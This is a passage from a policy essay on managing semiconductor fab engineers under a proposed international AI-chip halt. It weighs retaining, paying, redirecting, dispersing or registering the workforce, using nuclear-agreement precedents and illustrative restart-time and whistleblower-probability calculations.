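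Routine upkeep would be hard to separate from advances in fabrication. Hatch and Mowery found that yields improve mainly because engineers run deliberate experiments, and an inspector would have to decide whether an experiment that raises the yield from 80 to 85 per cent is upkeep or an advance. If the technical body prohibited such experiments, production crews would lose the work they learn most from, but if it allowed them all, a company could continue much of its development and call it yield improvement.

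The forgetting model roughly estimates how much skill a team would lose if it stopped work. The table assumes a hypothetical team with a monthly retention rate of 97 per cent. Nobody has measured this rate for fab engineers. Practice at half the normal level could mean a pilot line that processes a few wafers, or related work that uses about half of the team's skills.

| Months since the stop | Practice during the stop | Know-how left | Months of normal work to get back to 80% |
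|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | None | 48% | 31 |
| 24 | Half the normal level | 74% | 9 |
| 60 | None | 16% | 47 |
| 60 | Half the normal level | 58% | 24 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because the model leaves out faster relearning and the crew's manuals. A fab also would not have to wait until its crew reached 80 per cent, since it could sell chips at a poor yield, or a government in a hurry could accept the waste. The gap between the rows matters more than the number of months. After five years, the practised team has more than three times as much know-how as the idle one.

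This matters more to an agreement as time passes. In the early years, a government that broke the rules would not need its fabs, because it could train AI systems on chips it already had. Scher and colleagues accept that those chips may leave other governments little time to react. If production stopped completely, the chips would wear out, and after five years or so a would-be violator would depend much more on new ones. In this illustration, an idle crew would by then have lost most of its skill, while a crew on half practice would have kept more than half.

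### Five policies for the workforce

Governments could keep engineers at work in monitored fabs, pay them while the fabs stand idle, move them to other work, let them find their own jobs, or register and interview them. Governments could also combine registration with any of the other options. The entries in the table are inferences from the nuclear and chip-industry cases, since nobody has tried any of these policies on fab engineers under an AI agreement.

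| Policy | Restart time after withdrawal | Risk of secret hiring | Detection | Cost | Engineers' rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep producing in monitored fabs | Shortest, perhaps three to four months | Low | Good, as inspectors see the crew at work | Low, as the fab sells its chips | They keep their jobs, with inspectors present |
| Pay them while fabs stand idle | Short at first, longer each year | Low if pay matches outside offers | Good if the crew has to report for work | High | They have an income, but may not be free to leave |
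| Redirect to older chips or other industries | Longer, depending on how similar the work is | Moderate | Weak if monitoring of the fab ends | Moderate | They have work, perhaps not of their choosing |
| Let them disperse | Longest | Highest | Poor | Low for governments, high for engineers | They can move freely but lose their income |
| Register and interview them | Little direct effect | Lower | Best for following individuals | Depends on how many people it covers | The most intrusive policy |

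Keeping monitored fabs open resembles the 2015 nuclear deal, which let operators at Natanz stay in practice. The comparison is a reason for caution as well as a point in favor, because Iran could exceed the deal's limits within days of deciding to. A fab that made no AI chips could likewise be ready to make them. The same processes produce AI chips and the main chips in smartphones, as Scher and colleagues note, so a crew making phone chips would need new designs but few new skills. The wafers would then take about three months to pass through the fab.

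An agreement could lengthen the time a withdrawing government would need to resume making AI chips, without closing the phone-chip lines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply in quantity, and an advanced form of packaging in which TSMC dominates. If governments stopped making this memory and doing this packaging, the fabs could go on making phone chips and their crews would stay in practice, but a government that withdrew would have to restart both before it had a usable AI chip. The memory and packaging staff would lose their work, though some could move to ordinary memory or simpler packaging.

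Inspectors in an open fab would also get to know its staff. If thirty lithography specialists resigned within a few months, the inspectors could ask where they had gone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a precedent for this kind of permanent presence by keeping two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

An AI agreement could pay engineers to stay beside idle machines, as happened at Yongbyon. Scher and colleagues estimate that two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. If three plants each had 2,000 staff, as TSMC plans in Arizona, and each person cost $150,000 a year (an invented figure), the bill would be $900 million a year. The United States or China could easily afford that, although the bill could be much higher because plants in Taiwan may have many more staff. The lost chip production would be a much greater cost than the wages.

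Paying a fab's own staff would not be enough to keep it ready to restart, because it also depends on the toolmakers' service engineers. Governments would have to pay some of those engineers too, or accept that the restart would depend on companies in other countries. That dependence would help an agreement, because the Netherlands and Japan could refuse to send engineers to a country that had withdrawn. A country that made its own machines would not need those engineers, which is one reason China's work on lithography would matter to any such agreement.

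Pay also reduces the temptation to work on a secret project, but only if it comes close to what the project offers. Engineers recruited for China's EUV prototype received signing bonuses that started at $420,000. A government that couldn't match such offers might instead restrict its engineers' movements, as Iraq did when it stopped former weapons scientists from leaving the country. Engineers who cannot leave may do the same maintenance work as those who stay voluntarily for the pay, but they haven't agreed to it. An agreement could require governments to let engineers resign, though some of the workforce would then disperse.

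Redirecting engineers to older chips would preserve general skills such as tracing faults and controlling drift. The MIRI draft defines "advanced" chips as those made at 28 nm or finer, so a line making coarser chips for cars or power supplies would fall outside many of its limits. Benkard put the share of know-how that could carry over between two entirely different aircraft at no more than 70 per cent. An engineer moved from EUV lithography to a 90 nm line might keep less, since the older line has no EUV machines. Demand for older chips may also be too weak, as Renesas found at Kofu.

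Under the MIRI draft, the technical body stops monitoring a fab once it is satisfied that the fab has closed or changed its purpose. That makes sense for the machines, because inspectors will have seen them leave or change. But the engineers may still know how to run an advanced process, and nobody would have a duty to notice if they went elsewhere. After inspections end, the technical body could continue a light check, such as a yearly count of senior process engineers.

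Letting engineers disperse needs no programme and costs governments almost nothing at first, but it lengthens the restart. A government can't quickly recall people who have changed careers, moved abroad or retired, as Lockheed learned after its layoffs. The danger would also depend on who else is hiring. Few Soviet weapons scientists went to work for hostile states, although many had lost most of their income. Few legal employers wanted their skills, and travel to Iran or North Korea was a drastic step. A chip engineer, by contrast, can take a well-paid job at an ordinary company without knowing that some of its work supports a secret project.

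Governments could influence where dispersed engineers go. Scher and colleagues mention a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in high-technology defence work. They cite it as a precedent for sheltering whistleblowers, but a similar scheme could draw engineers away from a country that seemed likely to withdraw from the agreement. That country would see the scheme as an attempt to strip it of talent, and might withdraw sooner because of it.

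### Registers, interviews and whistleblowers

A register would list engineers with rare skills and record where they worked. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such tracking in less than a year, but they have little confidence in their estimates, which assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. The register would be most useful for detecting a project that needed many specialists of one kind, since several of them would leave their regular jobs at about the same time. It would be less useful for detecting the recruitment of retired engineers, such as some of China's EUV recruits, because nobody expects to find them at work.

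A register can also harm the people on it. A secret project could use a list of the few thousand engineers who know how to run an advanced fab to recruit them. Governments that thought an engineer was helping a violator could use it to find that person, much as Israel mapped Iran's scientists before the strikes of June 2025. The MIRI draft would allow military strikes as a last resort. Its examples of targets are hardware, facilities and similar assets, but it does not expressly rule out attacks on engineers. It could be amended to do so.

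Scher and colleagues would let an engineer's own government oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. Scher and Thiergart recommend neutral locations and guarantees of safety. The second arrangement seems more likely to produce honest answers, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a violation while an official from home is listening. Governments will resist it, partly because a private interview could also reveal trade secrets. Some may refuse interviews altogether, as Iran did with Fakhrizadeh.

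Scher and Thiergart also include employee interviews in their description of fab inspections. Interviews would be easier to arrange than a register of individuals, since an inspector in the building can ask a technician why the wafer count doesn't match the shipping records. The questions concern the fab and don't subject the technician to lifelong monitoring, whereas an engineer on a register might have to report every job change for decades because of skills learned legally before the agreement existed.

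Whistleblowers could report violations that inspectors miss. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, governments could not dismiss, blacklist, prosecute or confine people who reported violations in good faith, and confidentiality contracts would not bind them. Governments would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. The protection covers suppliers and contractors as well as employees, so it would include toolmakers' service engineers, who visit many fabs and would quickly notice machines missing from inspectors' lists.

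Chipmaking is well suited to this kind of detection because it needs so many people. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person on a secret project has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, and that each decides independently:

chance that at least one person reports it = 1 − 0.999^(number of staff)

The chance is about 10 per cent a year for a team of 100 and about 86 per cent for a fab with 2,000 staff. People would not actually decide independently, because a government that frightens one engineer frightens the rest, and many staff might not know that their work was forbidden. The calculation still shows why a whole fab is harder to hide than a laboratory, and even the EUV prototype in Shenzhen did not stay secret.

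### Preserve the skills or disperse them

If an AI agreement keeps fab engineers together, every country that has them can restart chip production faster. Letting them go slows those restarts, but it also puts specialists on the job market who could help a hidden project.

The strongest argument for dispersing fab engineers comes from the seven nuclear restarts, which were all quick and all had retained staff. If governments can't be sure that others will keep to an AI agreement, they will want a long warning before anyone breaks it, and a ready crew shortens that warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need ten years or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them. They don't specify whether the old engineers would still be available. With a practised workforce on the payroll, the country would probably need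 less time. A government that pays thousands of people to stand ready also gives its rivals a reason to suspect that it plans to leave the agreement.

The chief argument for preservation is that inspectors can watch people who come to work. A secret fab needs experienced engineers, and it will find them more easily if thousands have just lost their jobs. Preservation would also help the agreement survive politically. In 2006 an Iranian official gave idle scientists as one reason for ending the suspension of enrichment. If TSMC's engineers lost their jobs, they and their families would also press their government to end the halt. Scher and colleagues want the halt to end once people know how to build superintelligence safely, and the world would then want skilled chipmakers again.

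The danger of dispersing fab engineers depends partly on how likely a secret fab is. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could make frontier AI chips in a secret fab today, because the buildings are too large and the work too complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. If they are right, dispersal carries little immediate danger, and open withdrawal from the agreement is the greater worry. They add that secret fabs would become more feasible if dangerous AI needed less computing power.

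According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that pace, the computing needed would fall to 1/243 of the original amount in five years, and older, cruder chips might be enough. The proposed ban on AI research should slow this trend, but nobody knows by how much. If the ban fails, engineers whom governments had moved to older chips, where monitoring is weakest, would have the skills a secret project needs.

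What happens to the machines matters as much as what happens to the engineers. If a country's fabs stand intact, its retained engineers could restart them in months, and dispersing the engineers would delay a restart considerably. If an agreement has removed the EUV machines, the engineers have nothing to restart. They could still help develop replacements, but the former ASML staff in Shenzhen took years to build a prototype, and it had not made a working chip. With the machines gone, dispersing the engineers would add less warning time, while the risk of secret recruitment would remain. So keeping engineers at work seems safest where the agreement strictly limits equipment, and most dangerous where it leaves complete fabs standing. Limits on equipment are also easier to verify, because inspectors can count machines but not know-how.

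### Equal restart times

Governments may worry less about how long a rival needs than about whether the rival would get there first. Suppose country A secretly restarts its fabs, and country B finds out after some delay and immediately starts its own. If neither side stops the other, then

A's lead = B's restart time + delay before B finds out − A's restart time

B and the other members also have some time to respond before A's first chips arrive. That time is A's restart time minus the delay. The numbers in the table are invented.

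| A's restart time | B's restart time | Delay before B finds out | A's lead | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 1 month | 10 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 1 month | 1 month | 11 months |

When the restart times are equal, A gains only the month that B took to notice. This removes most of the reward for leaving early, whether both countries are fast or slow. It also slightly weakens the case for dispersal, because a retained workforce in every country need not tempt anyone to break out. But if both restarts are slow, there are 11 months for diplomacy, sanctions or inspections, compared with two if both are fast.

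The reasoning assumes that a lead in chips is what matters. If a few new chips were enough to build something catastrophic, a one-month lead could decide the outcome, and only the time to respond would matter. It also assumes that B can restart in time even after trusting the agreement and letting its crews run down. A government that doubted this would keep its own workforce whatever the agreement said, and its rivals would do the same.

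Equal restart times would be very hard to arrange. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and most of its experienced engineers are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan, so Taiwan cannot easily sign treaties as a state, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections through a special arrangement, as it already does for nuclear material. If the United States could call on Taiwan's engineers after a withdrawal and China could not, their restart times would differ greatly. China could respond by having more of its own engineers keep up their skills, and the United States would have trouble judging whether this restored the balance or gave China an advantage.

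Inspectors could not measure restart times directly either. They could count staff and wafers, check how many hours a crew had worked on each machine, and ask each country to limit practice to the same share of its former output. Iran's undeclared stock of centrifuge parts shows how a hidden reserve could make such calculations wrong. In chipmaking, the reserve might be spare parts, or retired engineers who had trained younger colleagues outside the monitored fabs.

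Scher and colleagues mention the more drastic option of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a member withdrew. They don't discuss the staff. If the infrastructure included fabs, many of the engineers would have to live abroad, and a government that left the agreement would have to persuade them to come home. They could refuse, and those who returned would have no fab to run.
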